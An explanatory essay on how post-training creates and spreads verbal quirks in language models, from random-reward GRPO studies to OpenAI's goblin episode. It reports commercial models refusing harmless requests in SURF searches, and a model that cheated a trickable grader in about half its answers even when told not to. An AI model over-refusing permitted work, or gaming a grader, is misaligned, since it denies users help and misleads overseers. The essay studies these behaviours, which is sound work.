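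The Beam equation and the toy model still differ in how the policy stores the habit. The Beam equation in effect uses one number for the phrase in both right and wrong answers, so the pushes from the two cancel, whereas the toy model uses a separate number for each combination, which prevents them from cancelling. A neural network is probably somewhere in between, since it uses many of the same parameters to write the phrase in any context but can also tie the phrase to a particular way of solving a problem.

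*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), another analysis of reinforcement learning, derives what it calls replicator-like dynamics for responses that follow the same strategy. In the standard replicator equation from biology, a type's growth rate depends only on how far its fitness exceeds the average, so two equally fit types would keep the same ratio apart from chance. The rich-get-richer effect is therefore not a general law of reinforcement learning, and Geodesic lists its dependence on the form of the policy as an open question.

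### Training on coin tosses

The most direct way to test what training does when rewards carry no information is to assign them at random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, giving each response a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1 percentage points.

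The model also wrote Python code more often after training with random rewards, in 95.6% of its answers to these problems, up from 65% before. It had no way to run the code and had to guess the output. Answers with code were right more often than answers without it, so this increase accounts for much of the gain in accuracy. But the rewards were random, so they could not have favoured code for its accuracy.

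Shao and colleagues trace the increase to clipping in GRPO. The algorithm often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. To keep the policy from changing too much, it stops raising a token's probability once that has grown by a set fraction, such as 20%, and stops lowering it once it has shrunk by the same fraction. A token that starts at 90% can't reach the upper limit of 108%, but clipping still stops the decrease at 72%. For a token that starts at 1%, both limits apply, at 1.2% and 0.8%. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally, so clipping shifts probability towards tokens that were already likely.

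When the researchers removed clipping, in three different ways, the steady increase in code disappeared. Accuracy then drifted by chance, rising in some runs and falling in others depending on the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. Clipping biases this drift towards common habits, so it would do nothing to start a nautical phrase that appears in one answer out of a thousand. It might help the phrase keep its form, since "aground" is a likely token once the model has written "has run".

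### How far the result holds beyond Qwen

The same random rewards did little for other model families or made them worse, including Meta's Llama 3 and the open model OLMo 2. Researchers disagree about the reason. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the Qwen gains to contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, against 3.8% for a Llama model. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

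*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the role of clipping. It finds that clipping under random rewards mainly makes the policy's outputs less varied. According to *Checking the Checkers*, it also found the clipping bias too small to provide a useful signal, and observed gains in models other than Qwen. Its explanation is that strong models suffer less from random rewards because they give few wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

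Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, held more of these factors constant. They trained two checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo 2 in 16 runs each, using the same answers and random rewards for both. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from soon afterwards, when OLMo 2's developers had begun training on more selective data. The test problems were synthetic, so leaked answers could not fully explain any gains.

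On answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint improved by an average of 4.5 points from a starting accuracy of 13.5%. Its best run ended at 80% and accounts for more than nine-tenths of the average gain. The other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average. The earlier checkpoint started at 2.5% and never ended above 9.5%. Luck therefore decided which runs improved, but only when the model was already close to the skill.

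Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept an instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. This suggests that random updates can bring out a quirk the model already has, provided that the training prompts evoke it. But the experiments measured a useful skill and did not test whether an arbitrary verbal habit would spread as far.

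### Different runs, different language

Automatic checks usually apply only to the final answer, so the reasoning before it can change freely as long as the answer stays right. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied how the wording of that reasoning changes. They took pretrained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained them on school arithmetic problems. For each model, five runs used reinforcement learning with a check of the final answer and five used SFT on worked solutions.

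To measure drift, the researchers cut each chain of reasoning short at various points and had three other language models predict the trained model's answer from the fragment, without the question. A separate test used the other runs of the same model and training method to make these predictions. The table gives each difference in legibility between reinforcement learning and SFT as a single number, which is negative when the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning.

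| Trained model | Three outside models as readers | Other runs of the same model as readers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Llama and Gemma drifted, but Qwen did not. The gaps stayed much the same when the researchers compared checkpoints of similar accuracy. In one example, a Llama model conflated the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. Sullivan and Koller attribute the contrast to how new the task was to each model. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, while Llama and Gemma had to find new behaviour. This is a plausible hypothesis, but the evidence comes from one dataset and three models that differ in many other ways.

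They also conclude that each run drifted in its own direction, because runs of the same model had trouble following one another's reasoning. Chance drift would produce this result, but so would reasoning that had simply become less informative, since any reader would find it hard to follow, including other runs of the same model. The SFT runs had also all imitated the same worked solutions, which would make them easier for one another to follow.

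The paper also proves that training on the final answer alone sets no upper limit on drift, whereas SFT does, because it ties the model to a fixed set of examples. Another theorem shows that any cap on drift also caps the reward. This doesn't imply that developers must accept strange wording to get good results, because the paper defines drift as the KL divergence of the model from human language, which grows without limit as the model becomes certain of its answers. Even a model that always gave the right answer in perfect English would count as having drifted infinitely far. The experiments did not test this theorem.

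### Sixty runs with a self-assigned reward

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, on its own ratings, and describes the work as mostly a toy project. The model answered questions about itself and about moral dilemmas. After each answer, the training program asked the same model what reward from 0 to 9 the answer should get, without giving any criteria, and used that number as the reward in GRPO. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but half used a different wording of the rating request.

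After 600 steps, every run was somewhat different. Some models spoke of bliss or love for the universe, one group of answers sounded like a party loyalist's, and others had turned into strings of hyphenated words. The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, but trained versions gave names such as Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China. Many also claimed to have feelings, which the original never did, although some of those models had begun to answer "Yes" to almost any question.

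This experiment is weaker evidence for neutral drift than it looks, because the reward was not neutral. The model scored its own answers, so a run that had moved slightly towards talk of bliss by chance might also have begun to rate such talk more highly. The experiment does show how much small chance differences can grow when the reward changes with the policy.

### What carries over to human feedback

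None of these experiments used human feedback. Sullivan and Koller used an automatic check, Shao et al. and Mao et al. used random numbers, with automatic checks for comparison, and Zhong used the model's own ratings.

Whole-response credit also applies when a reward model provides the score, because GRPO treats that score the same way as one from a program. With DPO, chance enters through the fixed set of comparisons instead of the rollouts.

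A quirk is less likely to be exactly neutral when a reward model scores the response. A program that checks a numerical answer gives nautical phrases no reward or penalty, but a reward model scores the whole response, and almost any change in wording will usually shift that score slightly. Over a long run, even a slight bias can outweigh chance. Chance drift should therefore matter most in training with automatic checks and in reasoning excluded from the reward model's input. Many current models go through both RLHF and training with automatic checks, so a habit could arise in one and appear in the other.

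### Whether large batches average luck away

An obvious objection is that developers train on large batches, in which good and bad luck should cancel. The Beam equation's constants allow a rough check. Each rollout with the phrase moves the log-odds by an amount proportional to its advantage divided by the batch size $N$. If the phrase has no real effect on reward, these pushes add up like coin tosses. After $T$ batches, the typical change in the log-odds is

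$$2\kappa\eta\sqrt{\frac{T\,p(1-p)}{N}}$$

where $p$ is the prevalence and $2\kappa\eta$ sets the speed of learning, as before. The table assumes a speed of 0.25, which gives a quirk with a selective advantage of 0.4 the value $c=0.1$ used earlier. The run has 1,000 batches of 1,024 rollouts, and the phrase appears independently in each.

| Prevalence | Rollouts with the phrase per batch | In the whole run | Typical average advantage due to luck | Typical change in odds due to luck |
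|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 102 | 102,400 | 0.003 | 8% |
| 1% | 10 | 10,240 | 0.01 | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,024 | 0.03 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 102 | 0.1 | 0.2% |

The objection is right for a quirk at 10%, because a batch of 1,024 rollouts contains about a hundred examples and their luck largely cancels. At 0.1% or below, a batch usually contains one example or none, so there is nothing to average within the batch. Even over the whole run, a quirk at 0.01% could have a selective advantage of 0.1 and still become rarer through bad luck. But a single example in a batch barely moves the policy in either direction. Luck can therefore make it hard to tell whether training favours a rare quirk, but it would hardly ever make the quirk common by itself.

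Chance has a larger effect in small batches. With 64 rollouts per batch, as in Zhong's experiment, every change in the last column is at least four times as large, and the odds of a quirk at 10% typically shift by about a third. Larger training steps have a similar effect, so developers who raise the learning rate along with the batch size lose some of the protection that larger batches provide. The calculation also assumes that the phrase changes only through its own examples. The experiment with keys and hammers suggests that a quirk that shares parameters with more common habits could change much more than its own few examples would cause.

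## How a quirk learned in one setting appears in others

A quirk that a model learns in one kind of conversation may stay there or spread to others. A trained behaviour transfers when it appears outside the settings that training covered. For example, if a model learns to use nautical phrases in cooking advice and then also uses them in comments on code, the phrases have transferred.

Developers rely on transfer for subjects that their examples don't cover. But those examples usually show where a behaviour should occur and seldom where it shouldn't, so the model may apply the behaviour too widely or in response to a cue that nobody intended.

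### Why examples leave the boundary open

Suppose developers want a model to correct false assumptions. They write 250 questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", each with a reply explaining that the person did not invent the thing. At least two rules fit these examples. The model could deny the claim only when it is false, or deny it whenever a question has this form. The second rule requires no knowledge of history, only recognition of a sentence pattern. Questions about genuine inventions would distinguish the two rules, but developers have no obvious reason to include them in a dataset about false inventions.

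Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built from Meta's Llama 3.1, had about 250 such examples in its SFT data. It learned something close to the second rule, and could deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes faults like this to the way developers assemble training data from separate chunks, each meant for one behaviour. Any incidental feature of a chunk, such as its phrasing or formatting, can come to trigger the behaviour.

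InstructGPT had the opposite fault of accepting false premises. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened because few of its training prompts contained false premises. Adding such prompts is the natural remedy, but Tülu 3's denials show how it can go too far when the data lack similar questions with true premises.

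### How SURF searches for misplaced behaviour

Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures). It needs only the ability to send prompts to a model, so it works on commercial models whose training data are secret. The user supplies a rubric that describes a behaviour and when it is out of place, such as contradicting a user who is right. SURF also needs a pool of attributes, which are short descriptions of prompts, such as "The query is in Russian". The researchers used a language model to extract these from Tülu 3's SFT prompts. The search then repeats five steps:

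1. SURF draws up to five attributes at random, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. A round typically produces 360 prompts.
2. The model under test answers each prompt.
3. A language model acting as judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it breaks the rubric. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts found so far. Each attribute gets a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that have it.
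5. The next round draws attributes in proportion to these weights.

Suppose SURF has kept three prompts. Two use formal wording and score 90 and 80, and the third mentions history and scores 40. Formal wording has a weight of 170 and history a weight of 40, so the next round draws formal wording about four times as often. Each search tends to settle on one type of failure, so the researchers usually ran 15 searches in parallel.

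### What SURF found in commercial models

The researchers looked for five behaviours in leading models of the time: writing unnecessary code, giving analysis that ignores the user's distress or other needs, adding unnecessary mathematics, contradicting a user who is right, and refusing a harmless request. Each search returned 75 prompts, and the table gives the percentage of them that produced a failure.

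| Model | Refusal | Contradiction | Analysis | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

A value of 100 means that all 75 prompts left at the end of the search drew unwarranted refusals. This could happen even if the model refused almost nothing in ordinary use, so these figures don't measure how common a fault is. Comparisons between models also need care because the attributes came from Tülu 3's own training prompts, which may have made its faults easier to find, and because Opus 4.5, which had the lowest scores for contradiction and refusal, helped to judge the answers.

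The failures were repeatable. Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from a search, reworded each one 20 times, and sampled 100 answers to every version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of per cent, except in mathematics, and rewording reduced it only slightly.

Some failures involved serious requests, as when a user told Opus 4.5 that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, and the model treated the message as a riddle whose answer was a donkey. Others involved trivial questions. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Haiku 4.5 replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." It rejected most small sums but tended to accept sums where the two numbers were equal or the first was twice the second.

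In 20 attempts at each wording, Haiku always answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "2+5=7?". The researchers found no clear rule behind this, and without Anthropic's training data they could not look for its source.

### How TURF traces a behaviour to its examples

Ai2 released all of Tülu 3's training data, so Murray and colleagues could search it for causes. Their second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), first uses a language model to write ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response. A second model converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. TURF then groups the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters.

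Suppose a user asks for an explanation of mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words and without code, and the model replies with a long program. TURF traces this failure as follows:

1. One judge describes the response in ten ways without seeing the rubric. This prevents it from merely noting that the response ignored the instructions.
2. A second judge sees the rubric and picks the three descriptions most responsible for the failure, such as a description saying that the response contains a lot of code.
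3. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data.
4. It counts which clusters the corresponding training prompts belong to.
5. It reports the feature of the user's prompt whose cluster has the highest count.

In this example, 847 of the 1,000 matches came from prompts that mentioned a programming concept, so TURF would identify that as the trigger. The count doesn't account for how common a feature is in the whole dataset, so a very common feature could score highly without causing the quirk. A high count is therefore a good reason to suspect a feature, but only a training experiment can confirm that it is the cause.

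### What the Tülu 3 data contained

SURF found that Tülu 3 wrote code when a prompt used formal vocabulary, even if the question was about language. TURF later traced 831 of 1,000 matches to prompts with highly formal wording. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from one coding dataset.

Tülu 3's answers also sometimes named Ai2 as the creator of other companies' models. Only 220 of the roughly 940,000 training prompts concerned the model's identity. But they were the only examples of their kind, so for almost every training question about who made an AI, the correct answer was Ai2. A pattern can be very rare in the whole dataset and still dominate one type of prompt. SFT also trains directly on each example, whether or not the policy would have produced it, which helps explain how 220 examples could have such a clear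 effect.

Tülu 3 also learned to associate LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, with SymPy, a Python library, and this affected its accuracy. In one mathematics dataset, which made up 6.8% of the SFT examples, 23% of prompts contained LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets, and 65% of responses used SymPy. Tülu 3 could not run Python, so it sometimes made up the output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary problems without changing their meaning, the model used SymPy 50% more often and its accuracy fell.

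A prompt's formatting could also suppress reasoning. The researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, with labels such as "Context:". Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Another model, Qwen2, changed little on the same questions, which suggests that the new format had not simply made them harder.

### Removing or balancing the examples

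Murray and colleagues tested causes directly by training models on altered versions of the data. Models rejected true inventions less often when the data had fewer examples that rejected false inventions or more examples that accepted true ones. In every case, they still rejected more than 90% of false inventions, so the correction preserved the intended behaviour.

The 250 examples were only part of the cause. They belonged to a set of about 11,000 prompts that trained the model to push back against users, and removing that set also made models less likely to reject true inventions. An audit of only the invention questions would have missed the broader set's contribution.

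The evidence is even clearer for a harmless habit of Tülu 3, which often ended solutions to two-part mathematics questions with "I hope it is correct". The phrase followed 93% of such questions in its training data. Models trained without the phrase never used it, so it did not come from pretraining. When the data mixed solutions with and without the phrase, the model used it more often when more of the solutions included it.

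Whether a quirk appears also depends on the context. Tülu 3 rejected fewer true inventions when the conversation already contained other exchanges, even ones where the assistant contradicted the user. Part of the learned trigger may therefore be a short question at the start of a conversation. Adding the long system prompts that Anthropic publishes to guide its Claude models' behavior also greatly reduced the failures that SURF could reproduce, though some remained.

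Later training did not reliably remove these habits. Ai2 published versions of Tülu 3 after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and the researchers tracked several habits across them, including very short answers in Malay and Indonesian. Some habits grew stronger and others weaker, but in general none disappeared, and the researchers found no simple way to predict the changes. The habit of using SymPy on LaTeX problems survived reinforcement learning on mathematics, where wrong answers earned no reward. All three sizes of Tülu 3, from 8 to 405 billion parameters, picked up the habits from the same SFT data, although the smallest did so most consistently.

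TURF searched only SFT data, not the comparisons used for DPO, and none of the training experiments included a full reinforcement learning stage. The results therefore show how imitating examples can attach a behaviour to the wrong trigger, but they don't show that training on human comparisons does the same. The underlying problem also applies to comparisons, because a rater who prefers one answer to another doesn't indicate where else that preference applies.

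### Which features become the trigger

When two features always occur together in training, something other than the data must determine which one the model relies on. Brown and Young studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using small neural networks that moved through mazes. In each maze, a network earned a reward for reaching an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. The reward was the same whether the network had learned to seek red things, crosses or only red crosses.

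The researchers trained 12 agents on one object each and another 96 on one object followed by a second. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first. The choices were fairly consistent, though nothing in training had determined them. The researchers then scored each object using the Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models also use. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of pairs left out of the calculation.

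Shape usually mattered more than colour, but the balance depended on the shape. Brown and Young fitted a table $M$ that describes how learning to value one feature changes the value of each other feature. For an agent that starts with no preferences and trains until its behaviour settles, the value of a new object relative to the trained one is

$$\frac{v_{\text{new}}}{v_{\text{trained}}}=\frac{\phi_{\text{new}}^{\top}M\,\phi_{\text{trained}}}{\phi_{\text{trained}}^{\top}M\,\phi_{\text{trained}}}$$

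where $\phi$ lists an object's features, with 1 for each feature it has and 0 for the rest. Their fitted table gives these results:

| New object | After training on a red cross | After training on a red diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Same shape, but blue | 63% | 42% |
| Red ring | 25% | 47% |

The reward worked the same way for both training objects, but the agent relied mainly on shape after training on the cross and slightly more on colour after training on the diamond. If language models behave similarly, a quirk could come to depend on a conspicuous sentence pattern rather than a subtler feature such as whether a claim is true.

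Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward. An early preference could also weaken a later one. If an agent trains on red diamonds and then on red crosses, it already values red by the second stage, so it can succeed while learning less about crosses. The fitted formula gives the cross shape 25% of the trained object's value, compared with 67% if the agent had trained on red crosses alone. These results are consistent with Tülu 3's SFT habits surviving later training, and they suggest that learning a wrong trigger early could slow learning the right one.

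The fitted model achieved about 90% of the largest improvement over random guessing that any model could achieve by adding up separate values for features. A version that ignored the order of the two stages did almost as well, so order had a real but small effect overall. These agents had only 4.8 million parameters and no pretraining, and earlier research had found that image networks like theirs tend to favour shape. The experiment supports a general account of how triggers form, but it can't show which features of text are most likely to become triggers.

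### How far a behaviour spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured spread in five language models. They used SFT to train each one to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and tested it on others, such as home repairs. For each pair of subjects, one line roughly described the results across models and training settings:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

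Here $p$ is the share of responses that show the behaviour, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The slope $\beta$ describes how strongly the behaviour in the new subject follows the behaviour in the trained one. If the intercept $\alpha$ is −1 (a value chosen for illustration) and the rate in medicine is 90%, the formula predicts a rate in home repairs of 42% with a slope of 0.63 and 30% with a slope of 0.37.

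Common training choices, such as the learning rate and the amount of training, mostly moved models along the same line, reducing spread mainly by making the model learn less of the behaviour. Updating only the last three layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice but made little difference to sycophancy, which appeared about as often in new subjects as in the trained one. How far a quirk spreads therefore depends partly on the type of quirk. The experiments used behaviours that were trained deliberately and strongly, so the line may not hold for a quirk that appears in one response in a thousand.

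The system prompt used in training, meaning the instructions placed before the conversation, also affects how far a quirk spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models, each to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts. They then measured how much less often the behaviour appeared under other system prompts.

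Behaviours spread more widely to other prompts when the training prompt put the model in a state close to its default, measured from its internal activity before fine-tuning. Greater distance from the default correlated with narrower spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one base model and 0.59 in the other. For example, after training under "You are a helpful assistant", a Qwen model mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers under that prompt and 39% under others.

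Two interventions support a causal link. When the researchers first trained the model to respond to a playful prompt as it would by default, behaviours it then learned under that prompt spread further. The gap between the training prompt and the others fell from 26 to 6 percentage points for sycophancy, though only from 62 to 51 for goblins. When they instead penalised changes to the model's default responses during the goblin training, mentions of goblins under other prompts fell from 39% to 4.5%.

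A distinctive prompt can therefore help keep a quirk from spreading, but it doesn't always succeed. OpenAI's training rewarded creature words under the Nerdy personality, and the habit spread beyond that personality. Zhao and colleagues found a similar result when they used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding problems with a grader it could trick. The training prompt cast the model as a programmer. The model cheated in about 50% of its answers under that prompt and 54% under one that explicitly prohibited cheating.

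### When preference training spreads too far

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) provides the closest evidence on preference training. The researchers used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions in which two opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism, lead to different but reasonable answers. For each pair of values, they used SFT, DPO or RLHF to train models to favour one side. The researchers, not raters, chose the preference labels, and in most runs every label favoured the same side.

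The trained preference was about as strong on questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training, as on the subjects they had included. It also appeared when the models answered in their own words. As training continued, the models became worse at following explicit instructions to argue for the other side, mainly because they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested value. Further SFT on that identification task alone restored much of the lost ability while largely preserving the trained preference.

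A consistent preference can thus affect a model's behavior far beyond the comparisons that produced it. That is useful if people would want it applied everywhere and harmful if it suits only some users, but the comparisons don't show which is the case.

The same problem may have occurred with real raters in InstructGPT. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues had instructed labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and they suspected that this led the reward model to favour hedging in general, even on questions with fairly clear answers.

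### When the same transfer helps

InstructGPT also provides an early example of useful transfer. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote one, whereas GPT-3 produced more story prompts. Ouyang and colleagues gave only selected examples and did not measure how often this worked, and they noted that the model often replied in English to requests in other languages. They did measure how well reward models transferred between groups of labellers. Models trained on four groups predicted the choices of a fifth 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for their own training groups.

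*CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) measured transfer between languages. It used a Skywork reward model built on a multilingual base model but trained only on English comparisons. On a benchmark covering 23 languages, the reward model picked the better of two responses 88.2% of the time. The researchers had EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter model, write 64 responses to each prompt in seven European languages. They paired the highest-scoring response with a much lower-scoring one and trained EuroLLM on the pairs with DPO.

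They then tested it on three languages that were absent from this training:

| Language | Starting score | Change after SFT on translated examples | Change after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian | 54.3 | −5.7 | +0.5 |
| Portuguese | 47.4 | −8.2 | +0.4 |
| Swedish | 52.8 | −5.2 | +0.2 |

The gains from DPO were small, but SFT made the model clearly worse. In another experiment, DPO on English pairs alone improved average scores in four of six other languages, by up to 1.8 points, and slightly lowered the other two. Responses written by a different model gave smaller and less consistent gains than on-policy responses. All the languages were European and used the Latin alphabet, the models had at most 9 billion parameters, and other language models judged the open-ended answers.

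This transfer probably works because many signs of a good answer, such as accuracy and relevance, are the same in Swedish as in English. A mistaken bonus for nautical phrases could carry over in the same way. Transfer is therefore most useful when the reinforced feature is still a sign of quality in the new setting, and most harmful when the feature only happened to accompany quality in the training data.

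Good behaviour can also spread between subjects. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that rewarding good behaviour in health conversations improved results on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. But good behaviour can fail to spread when the form of the task changes. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard RLHF made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks, where a model takes actions as well as answering. Good results in conversation are therefore weak evidence of what the same model will do when it edits files and runs commands.

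## How creature words spread through OpenAI's models

OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, which became noticeable in late 2025 and grew over several releases. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces the habit to a reward for making one optional personality sound playful.

### Complaints about tone

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1, although the company says the pattern may have started earlier. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked how often it used certain verbal tics. A safety researcher had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked OpenAI to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%.

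A 175% rise means 2.75 times as many mentions, but OpenAI did not publish the starting rate. If it was one response in 10,000, someone who read 1,000 responses after the rise would still have had only about a one-in-four chance of seeing the word "goblin". OpenAI could measure the change because it could count a known word across ChatGPT's traffic. No test score had fallen and no training metric had jumped, so OpenAI would have had little reason to count that word without the researcher's request. Even after the count, the rise did not seem especially alarming.

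### One personality, two-thirds of the goblins

Creature words became even more common with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. Gizmodo reports that some users complained of seeing "goblin" in "almost every conversation". OpenAI ran a second analysis and found that the words clustered in one part of ChatGPT.

Users could choose a personality, which placed a block of instructions before the conversation. The Nerdy personality told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise", to puncture pretension with playful language, and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. The number of mentions per response was therefore

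$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

times as high under Nerdy as elsewhere.

That ratio probably has several causes. The instructions encourage whimsical comparisons, and people who choose a personality called Nerdy may ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI thought the instructions explained only part of the pattern. The words seemed to become more common from one release to the next, so the company suspected that its personality training was amplifying them.

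### What the reward audit measured

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

OpenAI did not say how many datasets there were, but 21 is the smallest number that can give 76.2%, with 16 favouring creature words. If each dataset were equally likely to lean either way, independently of the others, 16 or more out of 21 would favour creature words only about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The percentage does not measure how strongly the reward favoured these words. A bonus of 0.01 points would count the same as a bonus of 1 point, and OpenAI did not publish the size.

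The audit also doesn't establish that the creature words themselves raised the reward. Responses that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. To separate the effect of the words from the effect of the playfulness, OpenAI would need pairs of responses that differ only in the creature, like the edited pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues made for jargon and flattery. Because training reinforces whole responses, the habit would spread in much the same way in either case, but the distinction matters for preventing a recurrence. If goblins only accompanied playfulness, a new reward for playfulness could encourage them again, or some other verbal tic.

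### Why more comparisons might not have helped

OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward came from human comparisons, a language model judge, or both. Whatever its source, the reward applied to responses the model was producing at the time, including those with creatures in them. Sparse coverage of the quirk in old preference data therefore can't fully explain its spread.

The reward may have been reasonable for each individual response. OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" could be charming, and a rater comparing two answers from an assistant meant to be playful might well have chosen the one that had it. The problem was repetition across responses, so more comparisons of single responses could have confirmed the bonus for goblins instead of removing it.

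OpenAI had no check for the reward's side effects. It applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, where creature metaphors suited the requested style, and discovered only later that these metaphors were also becoming more common in ordinary conversations.

### From Nerdy to ordinary conversations

To test whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training in samples generated with and without the Nerdy instructions. The mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both.

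Equal proportional growth can look very different in absolute terms. Suppose goblins appear in 1% of Nerdy responses, and that both rates then triple. In a million responses, split between Nerdy and other conversations as in ChatGPT, the numbers would be:

| | Nerdy | All other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 25,000 | 975,000 |
| Goblin responses before | 250 (1%) | 125 (0.013%) |
| Goblin responses after | 750 (3%) | 375 (0.038%) |

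Mentions of goblins would remain rare outside Nerdy, yet a third of them would appear in conversations where the user had not chosen it. Tripling the rate of a rare word adds about 1.1 to its log-odds. One would expect the same rise in both settings if the model had a single tendency to mention creatures, training strengthened that tendency, and the Nerdy instructions added a fixed amount to it.

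The spread of creature words from Nerdy responses to ordinary ones is the least certain step in OpenAI's explanation, because the evidence is only that the rates in both rose together. Another reward, or creature words in the training examples, could have raised both rates. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would show whether the ordinary rate still rose, but OpenAI published no such experiment. It concludes only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from Nerdy training.

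Zhao and colleagues trained a goblin habit under a playful prompt, the first sentence of the Nerdy instructions, and the habit mostly stayed confined to that prompt. This outside evidence seems at first to count against OpenAI's account.

Training a model to mention goblins under a non-default prompt increased mentions under other prompts when the model already had the habit. In one set of runs, the researchers taught models to mention goblins only under non-default prompts, and goblins then appeared in just 0.4% of answers under prompts that the training had not used. In another set, they first taught the habit under the default prompt and then repeated the training under a different one. Under the remaining prompts, the share of answers mentioning goblins rose from 46.4% after the first stage to 68.0% after the second.

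OpenAI's models may have followed a similar path, since "goblin" was already becoming more common with GPT-5.1. The comparison is loose, though, because Zhao and colleagues used SFT on examples that all mentioned goblins, whereas OpenAI's reward applied to whatever the policy wrote.

### How rewarded outputs became training examples

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop between reinforcement learning and SFT:

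1. The reward favours playful responses.
2. Some of those responses contain a creature word.
3. The word becomes more common in the policy's rollouts.
4. OpenAI uses model-generated rollouts as SFT examples.
5. A model trained on those examples produces the word more readily.

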